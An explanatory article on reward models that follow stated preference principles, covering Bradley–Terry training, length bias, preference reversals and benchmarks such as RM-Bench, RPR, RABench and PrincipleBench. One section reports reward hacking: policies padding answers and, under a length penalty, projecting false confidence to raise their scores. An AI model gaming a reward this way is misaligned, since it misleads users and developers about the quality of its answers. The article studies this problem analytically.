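# Reward models that follow unseen preference principles without retraining, and how this is tested

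## Reward models and the preferences built into them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's responses to a prompt, as a stand-in for someone's preferences. Developers use the scores to train the language models behind chat assistants and to pick the best of several drafts. Most reward models learn one preference from examples and keep it. Some newer ones also take in a principle when they are used. A principle is a sentence in ordinary language about what makes one response better than another, and these models are meant to follow it even if it never appeared in their training.

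Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils in Denver. One response reads "About 95 °C." Another gives the same figure and explains that air pressure falls with altitude, which lowers the boiling point by roughly one degree for every 300 metres, and that the weather shifts it a little. Both are correct. A kettle manufacturer with a customer-service bot would want the short answer, and someone building a research assistant would want the long one. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between service bots and research assistants in *RewardAnything*, and argue that a reward model should score the same responses to the same prompt very differently in the two settings. An ordinary reward model cannot do this because of how it is trained.

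### Learning a score from pairs

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from comparisons. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater (usually a person, sometimes another model) picks the better one. Comparing answers is easier than grading them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still know which of two answers is more accurate.

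The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score from the reward model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the long Denver answer scores 2.0 and the short one 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives the long answer a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so in the Denver example the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if they chose the short one.

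A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. Zhao proves that adding any constant to all of those scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means that an answer is more likely to be preferred to one that scores 1.0 on the same prompt, not that the answer is good.

The reward model r takes only a prompt and a response, with no separate input to identify the customer, such as the kettle manufacturer. If 100 raters compare the Denver answers and 70 choose the long one, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which requires a score gap of about 0.85. The trained model then ranks the long answer first every time, for every customer, and the 30 dissenting raters only make the gap somewhat smaller. A developer could describe the customer in the prompt, but a model whose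 training pairs contained no such descriptions had no examples from which to learn how they should affect the score.

Most preference datasets also omit the raters' reasons. They record only which response won, as Yu and colleagues note, and many public ones do not even document the criteria that the raters followed. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing answers to a medical question prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. More data of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look exactly like one that makes a response good. In this sense,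 a reward model holds a single, unstated preference, because its scores imply some trade-off between brevity and detail that nobody chose or wrote down.

### Forms of reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number per response. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often after some reasoning, and the developer's software extracts a score or verdict from the text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that in some reasoning tasks generative models typically outperform scalar ones built on the same base model but score responses more slowly.

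There is also a kind of reward model that nobody sets out to build. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Yet the result contains a reward, for which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the formula:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model (normally the model before this training), and β is a constant. A response that training has made more likely has a positive implicit reward. If the long Denver answer has become four times as likely as before and the short one half as likely, then with β at 0.1 their implicit scores are 0.14 and −0.07.

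Reward models also differ in how many responses they judge at once. Pointwise scoring rates each response alone, pairwise scoring compares two, and listwise scoring ranks a whole list in one pass. Bradley–Terry training uses pairs, but the resulting scalar model scores pointwise. The choice mostly affects the amount of computation. Ten responses need ten pointwise scores, one listwise ranking, or 45 comparisons if a pairwise model judges every pair, and a generative model may write a page of reasoning for each comparison.

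### What the score is for

The simpler use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, and the language model doesn't change.

In reinforcement learning the scores change the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes a response, receives the score as its reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. This problem has an exact solution:

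π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the DPO reward again, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison.

The solution also shows that a small β can turn a mild preference among raters into something close to a rule. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either Denver answer, and the reward gap is the 0.85 learned from raters who split 70 to 30. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the long answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. That share rises to 84% with β at 0.5 and to 99.98% with β at 0.1. The size of the gaps therefore matters in reinforcement learning, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can agree on the order of every pair and still produce different policies.

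### How an unstated criterion turns into a bias

Raters may choose a longer answer because it is more thorough or more accurate, or because they mistake length for effort. Length is the easiest of these for a model to detect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines length bias as the tendency of reward models to favour longer responses because of spurious correlations in the training data, and suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Raising the score without improving quality is called reward hacking, and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), identifies exploiting writing style, especially length, as its most common form.

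The classic demonstration is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used models that are small by present standards. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets in which the longer response won only slightly more often than the shorter one. The preference for length was much stronger in the reward models, whose scores had a correlation with length of 0.55 to 0.72. Reinforcement learning on one of these rewards, for question answering, increased the average answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, they could attribute only 2% of the gain in reward to anything other than length. The share was 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

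Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On the question-answering data, simulated raters preferred this policy's answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The near-tie is fairly good evidence that the learned reward added little beyond rewarding length. It is poor evidence that longer answers were better, because the simulated raters were themselves language models and, as Singhal and colleagues concede, may have been biased toward length.

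Earlier reward models tended to favour long answers, but this is not true of all current ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length effects in all five reward models it tested, but several of the newer ones penalised verbosity, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated their data to counter the earlier bias towards length. General-purpose language models prompted to act as judges also differ in their preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones.

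Adjusting the reward from outside the reward model can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length while training a small Llama model by reinforcement learning. The answers got shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither change happened in the runs without the penalty. They explain that length and confidence are both linked to what the reward model scores highly, so when the penalty made longer answers less rewarding, the policy learned to raise its score by expressing more confidence.

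Whether a preference for longer responses counts as a bias depends on who is using the reward model. It is roughly what the research assistant's developer wants, but it is a defect for the kettle manufacturer. A reward model that penalises verbosity would suit the manufacturer but not the developer, so the problem would remain.

### RM-Bench and its hard split

Ranking a wrong answer above a right one because the wrong one looks better counts as an error in any setting. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models for this error. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the wrong one contains a subtle error. The prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety.

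Each response is then written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "normal" split contains the three comparisons in which the styles match. In the "easy" split the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" split the wrong answer does. In the chat domain, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489.

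In one example from the paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored three versions of a response to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the response false and lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

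The scores in the 2024 paper are now outdated, but they explain why the hard split attracted attention. The reward model with the highest overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons and 74.7% of normal ones, but only 46.6% of hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

RM-Bench tests only for correctness, which in the safety domain means choosing properly between answering and refusing. The two Denver answers could not form a test item because both are correct. A high score on the hard split therefore shows that style does not easily override substance in a reward model's rankings, but not whether the same model could rank the short answer first for one customer and the long answer first for another.

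### Putting the criterion into words

The idea of stating the criterion in language is older than today's chat assistants. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, listed a reward function conditioned on natural language instructions as a research direction. Four years later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and had a language model label pairs of responses, using one randomly drawn principle for each pair. They then trained a conventional preference model on the labels. The principles affected this model's scores only through the labels, so changing a principle required new labels and new training. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, put the principles in the reward model's input, next to the prompt and the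 response, so they could change the scores by editing a sentence. In 2025, Yu and colleagues named this ability "principle-following" and built a benchmark for it, arguing that the work on SALMON had never systematically tested how well its reward model adapted to new and varied principles.

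## What it means for a reward model to follow a stated principle

A principle-following reward model takes one more input than the ordinary r(x, y). Yu and colleagues define its task this way: given a principle P, a prompt Q and candidate responses X₁ to X_k, the model should give each response a score

S(P, Q, X) → a real number

that reflects how well the response adheres to P. P may also combine several criteria in order of priority. For the Denver question, S should be higher for the short answer when P is "prefer the concise answer" and higher for the long one when P is "prefer the comprehensive answer".

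When P is fixed, S is an ordinary reward model, so S is in effect a family of reward models that share one set of weights. *PReMISE* (2026) treats rubrics (lists of criteria) for language models that act as judges in the same way. It counts a fixed judge with a different rubric as a different evaluator.

This notation allows P to have no effect. A model that takes the principle as input but does not use it, so that S(P, Q, X) = r(Q, X) for every P, is still a function of the right type.

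### Why agreement with the labels is not enough

A reward model can score well on a simple test of principle-following while ignoring the principles. Suppose each test item has two responses and a principle, with a label for the better response under that principle, and the score is how often the model agrees with the label. If the labelled response in 90 of 100 items is also the one most people would choose without any principle, a model that ignores the principles but recognises generally good answers scores 90%. For example, if the principle is "explains the effect of altitude correctly", and the long Denver answer competes with one claiming that thin air raises the boiling point, any competent reward model gets the item right without using the principle.

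A model can score well on a test of stated criteria without seeing the criteria. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on Preference Bench, a set of 1,998 comparisons that GPT-4 synthesised, each with its own criterion. Without the criteria, the models matched 80% to 95% of the labels. The top scorer was Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on similar data to judge by stated criteria. It matched 95.0% of the labels without the criteria and 95.1% with them, so its score is not evidence that it uses a stated criterion, though it may well be able to.

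### Basic and non-basic judgments

Pitis and colleagues derive a stricter test from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgments. A basic judgment is meant to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and a non-basic one is not. Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, first put the distinction in terms of facts, calling a judgment basic to a person if no conceivable change in factual assumptions would make that person revise it. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, retells one of Sen's examples, in which someone says that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. The judgment is non-basic if they would no longer make it were the poor to have become poorer and the rich a lot richer.

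Pitis and colleagues say that many, perhaps most, comparisons between responses require a non-basic judgment from the rater. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where they live. "The long Denver answer is better" is also non-basic, because the kettle manufacturer's needs reverse it.

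Sen also noticed that one can show a judgment is non-basic by finding a circumstance that changes it, but nobody can check every conceivable circumstance to show that a judgment is basic. Even the judgment that "the correct temperature is better than a wrong one" fails for a teacher who is collecting plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice exam.

This borrowing stretches Sen's idea a little, because Sen had changes of fact in mind and "prefer the concise answer" is another value judgment. The idea fits better when the added text describes a situation, such as a customer reading on a small screen. Pitis and colleagues call both kinds of text "context".

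The stricter requirement follows directly. Take two responses A and B to the same prompt, a principle P₁ under which A is better, and a principle P₂ under which B is better. A model follows both principles only if

S(P₁, Q, A) > S(P₁, Q, B) and S(P₂, Q, B) > S(P₂, Q, A).

This is a preference reversal, in which the same two responses swap places when the principle changes. For a model that ignores the principle, the conditions become r(Q, A) > r(Q, B) and r(Q, B) > r(Q, A), which cannot both be true. Leaving ties aside, such a model gets exactly one of the two judgments right on every pair, so it scores 50% however well it recognises quality.

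A model that guesses at random also averages 50%, but it gets both judgments right on about a quarter of the pairs, while the model that ignores the principle never does. A model that gets a share a of the individual judgments right must reverse correctly on at least 2a − 1 of the pairs, so an accuracy of 90% implies correct reversals on at least 80% of them.

A reward model should reverse its preference only when a change in the principle changes which response is better. If "prefer the concise answer" is replaced with "prefer the answer that wastes fewer words", the model should still prefer the same response, and a model that switched would be reacting to the wording.

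### Judging errors and guessing errors

Without a stated principle, a reward model has to judge the responses and, in effect, guess what the person wants. Pitis and colleagues use a short derivation to separate the errors from these two tasks.

Let Δ_z be the true gap between two responses in context z, meaning how much more the first is worth than the second, and let Δ̂_z be the gap that the model predicts for that context. The prompt alone leaves the context open. Let p(z) be the true probability of each context given the prompt, and p̂(z) the probability that the model in effect assigns to it. Pitis and colleagues take the overall gap to be the average over contexts:

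Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z and Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

Subtract Δ̂ from Δ, then add and subtract Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, which changes nothing, and regroup:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The sum containing Δ_z − Δ̂_z is the judging error, which remains even when the model is given the context. The sum containing p(z) − p̂(z) is the guessing error, which counts most in contexts where the model predicts a strong preference.

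Often there is one true context c, and the model assumes a single context g. The same trick, this time with Δ̂_c as the intermediate value, gives

|Δ_c − Δ̂_g| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_g|

Suppose the kettle manufacturer wants concise answers, and let the gap be the value of the short Denver answer minus the value of the long one. The true gap is +2, so the short answer wins 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. Given the principle "concise", the model would predict a gap of +1.5, or 82%. Without a stated principle, it guesses "comprehensive" and predicts −1, or 27%. Its error is |2 − (−1)| = 3. The judging error is |2 − 1.5| = 0.5 and the guessing error is |1.5 − (−1)| = 2.5, so the bound, which is their sum, is also 3.

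The bound equals the error here only because 1.5 lies between 2 and −1. If the model had overshot and predicted +2.5 under "concise", its error would still be 3, but the bound would be 0.5 + 3.5 = 4.

Supplying the principle makes g equal to c, which removes the guessing error of 2.5 and leaves the judging error of 0.5. An error of 0.5 cannot reverse the verdict when the true gap is 2, but it can when the true gap is 0.3. The judging error still includes some guessing, because a one-sentence principle rarely settles every case. For example, "concise" does not settle whether one clause about altitude is too much. Somebody also still has to choose the principle, and if the manufacturer asks for comprehensive answers by mistake, a model that follows the principle perfectly will rank the long answer first.

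The gain also depends on whether the model uses the principle. If the model predicts −1 whatever the principle, its predictions for the two contexts are identical, so its guessing error is zero and its judging error is the full 3. Supplying the principle then achieves nothing. The bound holds for every model, so showing that stated principles help requires an experiment.

Pitis and colleagues also consider how specific a context should be. Without any context, all the difficulty lies in judging the responses. A context like "The preferred response is [y]" makes judging trivial, but finding the right context is then as hard as writing the answer. They conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

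The averaging assumption is an idealisation. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard training on comparisons from people with different aims combines their preferences by something like a Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others, rather than by averaging what the responses are worth to each person. The version with a single true context does not need the averaging assumption.

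### The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to test whether models use a stated context. The datasets contain 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, or more than 20,000 judgments. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and two criteria, with each criterion favouring a different response. No prompt occurs in both the training and the test set.

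Pitis and colleagues took 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write nearly everything else. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories from a list of 40, such as "Scientific Rigor" and "Humor and Entertainment Value", and wrote two specific criteria and a good response for each criterion. In a separate step, it criticised the result and rejected items that failed any of five requirements, including that a sizeable share of reasonable people might adopt each criterion and that both responses be of high quality. About 32,000 pairs remained. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, and a last round of filtering left the final set.

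One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours verified nutritional and historical facts, and in its matching scenario a pupil writes the essay for a nutrition class. The other criterion favours attention to the economic impact on the food industry, and in its scenario the essay is for a business competition. One response mentions vitamin C and the Canadian origin of Hawaiian pizza, while the other discusses sales and supply chains.

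A model could match that criterion to the right response largely by its vocabulary. Pitis and colleagues accept that the items are rather easy once the context is known, but they preferred easy items to ambiguous ones. They judged 100 criteria items and 100 scenario items without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The Denver contrast could not appear in the dataset because the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo ruled out criteria about the "level of detail" or "simplicity" of a response. They also asked for pairs of criteria that are independent of each other, not direct opposites. RPR therefore tests whether a model can find the response with the right content or manner, but barely tests whether it can set aside a preference for longer responses.

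The 2024 experiments tested two ordinary scalar reward models (UltraRM and Mistral RM), Prometheus-2, four versions of Llama 3, GPT-4 Turbo, and a context-aware reward model that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned from Mistral RM. These models are all old now, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing conditions. The table gives the percentage of labels that each of the main models matched.

| Model (2024) | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion given | RPR, scenario given | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, criterion given |
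|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Prometheus-2, 7B | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, 7B | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.9 |

Prometheus-2 had the highest score on Preference Bench and the lowest in this table on RPR with criteria. Ordinary reward models did surprisingly well. UltraRM, for example, was not trained to take criteria, but it reached 87.6% when Pitis and colleagues added the criterion to its input. Every model did worse with scenarios than with criteria, which fits the conjectured trade-off, because a model given a scenario has to work out the criterion itself.

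The scores without context are close to 50% but not exactly 50%, presumably because each test pair was counted once, under one of its two criteria. If so, the scores measure single judgments, not reversals. By the 2a − 1 rule, an accuracy of 98.5% still implies correct reversals on about 97% of pairs, while Prometheus-2's 79.9% implies only about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo was at a disadvantage because it gave each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke its ties at random. The Llama models' scores were probability-weighted averages, which seldom tie.

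Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 34,000 examples. They used one judgment from each RPR training pair with its criterion, another with its scenario, and 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback with a generic context such as "Overall quality". The model's 98.5% score is weak evidence that it can follow unfamiliar principles, because the test items came from the same process as the RPR training pairs. A better test is Multifaceted Bench, another group's dataset, which uses system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a language model) as the context. On that dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%, compared with 68.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

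Another experiment suggests that the reversals helped. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 40,000 examples from the training set that accompanies Preference Bench, where every comparison has a criterion but the criterion rarely decides the outcome. Accuracy rose to 97.6% on Preference Bench but fell to 64.1% on Multifaceted Bench, below the untuned model's score. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

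RPR is entirely synthetic and has few examples in each category. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) reused its test set for personalised evaluation but kept only five categories, because the others had too few examples. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the reversal idea to 10,794 comparisons by real users of the LMArena website. GPT-4o read each pair of responses and proposed criteria that would favour each one. This turned every comparison into two items, one whose label matches the user's original choice and one whose label is reversed. A context-blind model that agrees with 68% of the users' choices therefore gets only 32% of the reversed items right. With the criteria, a 4-billion-parameter model that Jia and colleagues trained for the task reached 97.3%,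 and GPT-4.1 reached 92.0%. The responses and original choices are real, but the criteria are a language model's guesses at what might have motivated someone.

### What counts as a supplied principle

A user who writes "answer in one sentence" puts an instruction in Q, not P. The instruction is for the policy, which writes the response, while P is for the judge, and the policy may never see it. The two can conflict, as when a user asks for a full explanation and the company's principle favours brevity. Pitis and colleagues kept them apart by placing the criterion outside the conversation, and they told the general-purpose language models to ignore other aspects of the response, such as overall quality. The distinction is less clear with system prompts, since Multifaceted Bench uses text meant for the policy as the judge's standard.

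A user profile describes a person and leaves the judge to infer what that person would prefer. Pitis and colleagues wrote five profiles with GPT-4 Turbo's help and had the same model relabel the RPR test set from each one's point of view. Their fine-tuned model agreed with 80.3% of these labels on average with the profile and 52.8% without it. For one profile, agreement without context was only 31.3%, so the model's default preferences usually conflicted with that person's. Agreement was also lower when GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from examples of the person's choices, averaging 63.7% with two examples and 76.2% with 32.

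Other methods skip the description and learn from the examples directly. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses example judgments to update some of a reward model's weights for each user at the time of use, so it is not zero-shot. It also proves that if every example judgment is reversed, the resulting change in the score gap between two responses has the same size and the opposite sign. This does not guarantee that the verdict reverses. If the gap starts at +1 and the examples lower it to +0.5, the reversed examples raise it to +1.5, and the same response wins both times.

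Some judges write their own criteria. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the general guideline is fixed, but the specific criteria and their weights change with each pair. Because the model generates these criteria, it must again infer what the person wants. *AdaPRA* (2026), which judges the work of data-science agents, is a borderline case. Its judge receives rubrics as input but may revise them, after which its verdict no longer follows only what the user supplied.

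### Principles that settle nothing, and principles that favour bad answers

Suppose the principle is "be polite", and both Denver answers are equally polite. If S measures only adherence to P, the scores should be equal. A model that scores the long answer higher has not broken the principle, but the difference comes from its default preference, so the item should count neither for nor against its ability to follow principles. Whether a principle separates two answers can depend on its wording. A five-word answer and a 40-word answer both satisfy "stay under 50 words", but "prefer the shorter answer" separates them. Pitis and colleagues avoided such underdetermined comparisons by requiring that each criterion clearly favour one response.

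A principle can also favour the worse answer. The exam-writing teacher and a developer who needs examples of bad responses both have legitimate uses for such a principle. By the definition, a model follows it only if it scores the worse answer higher. Perhaps a reward model should resist some principles, but deciding which to accept is a different ability from judging by the one supplied, and a model that fails to detect a principle has not resisted it.

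Pitis and colleagues used 1,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena to test whether models would follow a reversed criterion. They told each model that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that reversed all its usual verdicts would agree with the human labels as often as it normally disagrees with them. Full reversal would have lowered agreement to 28% for GPT-4 Turbo and 22% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, but the actual figures were 39% and 35%. UltraRM's agreement fell only from 77% without the criterion to 72% with it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, also report that a small judge model's verdicts changed little when they reversed its rubrics.

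The fine-tuned Mistral model, which scored 98.5% on RPR, should have dropped to 23% but dropped only to 52%. Its RPR training items contained only good responses and criteria that reasonable people might hold, so it had probably learned to choose between two kinds of good answer but not that a principle could ask for a bad one.

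## What counts as an unseen principle

The fine-tuned Mistral model did far better on RPR's test criteria than on a principle that asked for bad answers, although it had trained on neither. A claim that a reward model follows "unseen" principles therefore means little unless we know how those principles differ from the ones in training. The table gives an example of each kind of difference, using the choice between concise and comprehensive answers.

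| What is new | Principles in training | Principle in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Prefer the concise answer" | "Favour the reply that makes its point in fewer words" |
| Principle of a known kind | "Prefer the concise answer" and others about length | "Prefer the answer that leaves out background nobody asked for" |
| Kind of principle | Principles about tone and accuracy, none about length or coverage | "Prefer the concise answer" |
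| Combination with priorities | "Prefer the correct answer" and "Prefer the concise answer", each on its own | "Correctness comes first; between two correct answers, prefer the shorter" |
| Direction | "Prefer the comprehensive answer" and others like it, none favouring brevity | "Prefer the concise answer" |

"Prefer the concise answer" appears twice in the last column, because how new a principle is depends on the training set.

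A model that handles each part of a principle well can still fail on a new combination. Suppose the short Denver answer were "About 100 °C", which is wrong. A model that adds its scores for correctness and brevity, instead of putting correctness first, might choose it over the long correct answer.

A principle that reverses the preference seen in training is harder still to follow. If every training principle favours fuller answers, a model can get all its training examples right by always choosing the fuller answer and ignoring the principle. Given "prefer the concise answer", it would then get every pair wrong, which is worse than guessing.

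In all five cases, "new" means absent from the reward model's own training. Concision, politeness and most other everyday standards already appear in the underlying language model's original training text. Apparent generalisation from reward training may therefore come from that earlier training, so a fair test also needs a score for the same language model before reward training.

### The RewardAnything split

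Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. They sampled 50 of them for their benchmark, RABench, and used the other 150 to train their reward model, RewardAnything. The training and test prompts came from different datasets.

This split rules out memorised principles, but it does not test new kinds of principle, because the test and training principles come from the same five categories. For example, 47 of the 200 principles concern style, so a random draw of 50 would put about 12 of these in the test and leave about 35 in training. Near-duplicates could make the test easier still. If a test principle has one close paraphrase elsewhere in the pool, there is a 75% chance (150 in 199) that the paraphrase is in the training set. With three close paraphrases, the chance that at least one is in training is about 99%. Yu and colleagues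 describe the 200 principles as distinct, but distinct principles can still favour the same responses.

The pool also includes a style principle that favours "clear, concise language" and a content principle that encourages detailed responses with examples. Unless all the principles favouring concision, or all those favouring detail, ended up in the test set by chance, the model was trained on both kinds.

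The two halves also share a labeling method. Several language models scored the responses and an algorithm extracted their consensus, although people checked only the test labels. Some of the reward model's success may therefore come from learning how such a panel scores responses against a principle. Results on this split are reasonable evidence that the model can apply a new principle of a known kind, but weak evidence about new kinds or new directions.

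Yu and colleagues used one principle from outside the pool, in a case study on training a safer chat model. The principle is a new combination of goals ranked by priority, including refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, and gently offering alternatives when a refusal is necessary. However, they evaluated the trained chat model, so the case study is only indirect evidence about the reward model's judgments.

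### The RLBFF split

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) took its principles from people's written comments on responses. More than 7,000 annotators had explained in a few sentences what was good or bad about each response. A language model turned these comments into short principles, each with a "yes" or "no" for whether the response satisfied it. After filtering, about 33,000 judgments remained, covering 1,414 distinct principles. More than half of the judgments use a one-word principle, such as "clarity".

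The most common words in these principles are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". Wang and colleagues test all three qualities, along with four others, in their own benchmark, PrincipleBench, using wordings such as "clarity of expression" and "accuracy of facts". Another test principle, "avoidance of repetition", also appears among the examples they quote from the training data. The 487 test items come from a validation set that they never used for training, so the responses are new, but most of the principles are the same as, or close to, those in the training data.

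PrincipleBench can therefore test whether a model applies familiar principles to new responses as people would, since its labels come from human annotators, but not how the model handles an unseen principle. The long training list makes unseen principles harder to test, because nearly all everyday principles closely resemble at least one of the 1,414 on it. A long list may well make the model more useful, since its users are less likely to need an unfamiliar principle.

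The list probably also lacks principles that oppose each other. The examples that Wang and colleagues quote all describe good qualities, even "avoidance of repetition", which they class as a negated principle. A "no" for clarity teaches the model to recognise an unclear response, but not to prefer one. The test principles do not set concise against comprehensive answers either. "Avoidance of repetition" and "completeness of essential information" come close to conflicting, but a single answer can satisfy both.

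### Essay rubrics from an unfamiliar skill

*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) did hold out whole categories, though for grading school essays. Its dataset contains 500 argumentative essays by US pupils, with human grades from 0 to 4 on six rubrics. There are two rubrics for each of three skills. For example, one rubric for "argument generation" concerns counterarguments and the other concerns the use of facts and opinions.

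Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the four rubrics for two of the skills. They then gave it the text of the two remaining rubrics and had it use them to grade essays. They repeated this until each skill had been left out of training. They also set aside a fifth of the essays for testing, so the combined results cover 600 grades.

They then varied how much the model learned about the test essays, without ever showing it grades on the unfamiliar rubrics. In the strictest setting, the model did not train on the test essays at all. In a second setting, it trained on them with grades that an earlier version of itself had predicted for the four familiar rubrics. In the most generous setting, it trained on them with human grades for those rubrics. The main measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each grade level equal weight, so a model cannot score well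 by predicting only the common grades.

| Model | What it saw of the test essays in training | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, not fine-tuned | Nothing | 37.2% | 0.222 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | Nothing | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | Predicted grades on familiar rubrics | 41.2% | 0.376 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | Human grades on familiar rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, not fine-tuned | Nothing | 49.2% | 0.410 |
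| GPT-5, not fine-tuned | Nothing | 53.2% | 0.450 |

Fine-tuning on other rubrics helped, but it may not have improved the model's understanding of new ones. Accuracy in the strictest setting rose by only 2.7 percentage points, while macro F1 rose by 0.131. Kumar and colleagues explain that the original Llama model gave most essays one of a few common grades. Training on familiar rubrics taught it to use the whole scale, which helps with any rubric. GPT-5, given only the essay and the rubric, did better than every fine-tuned version, which suggests that general ability mattered more than practice with rubrics.

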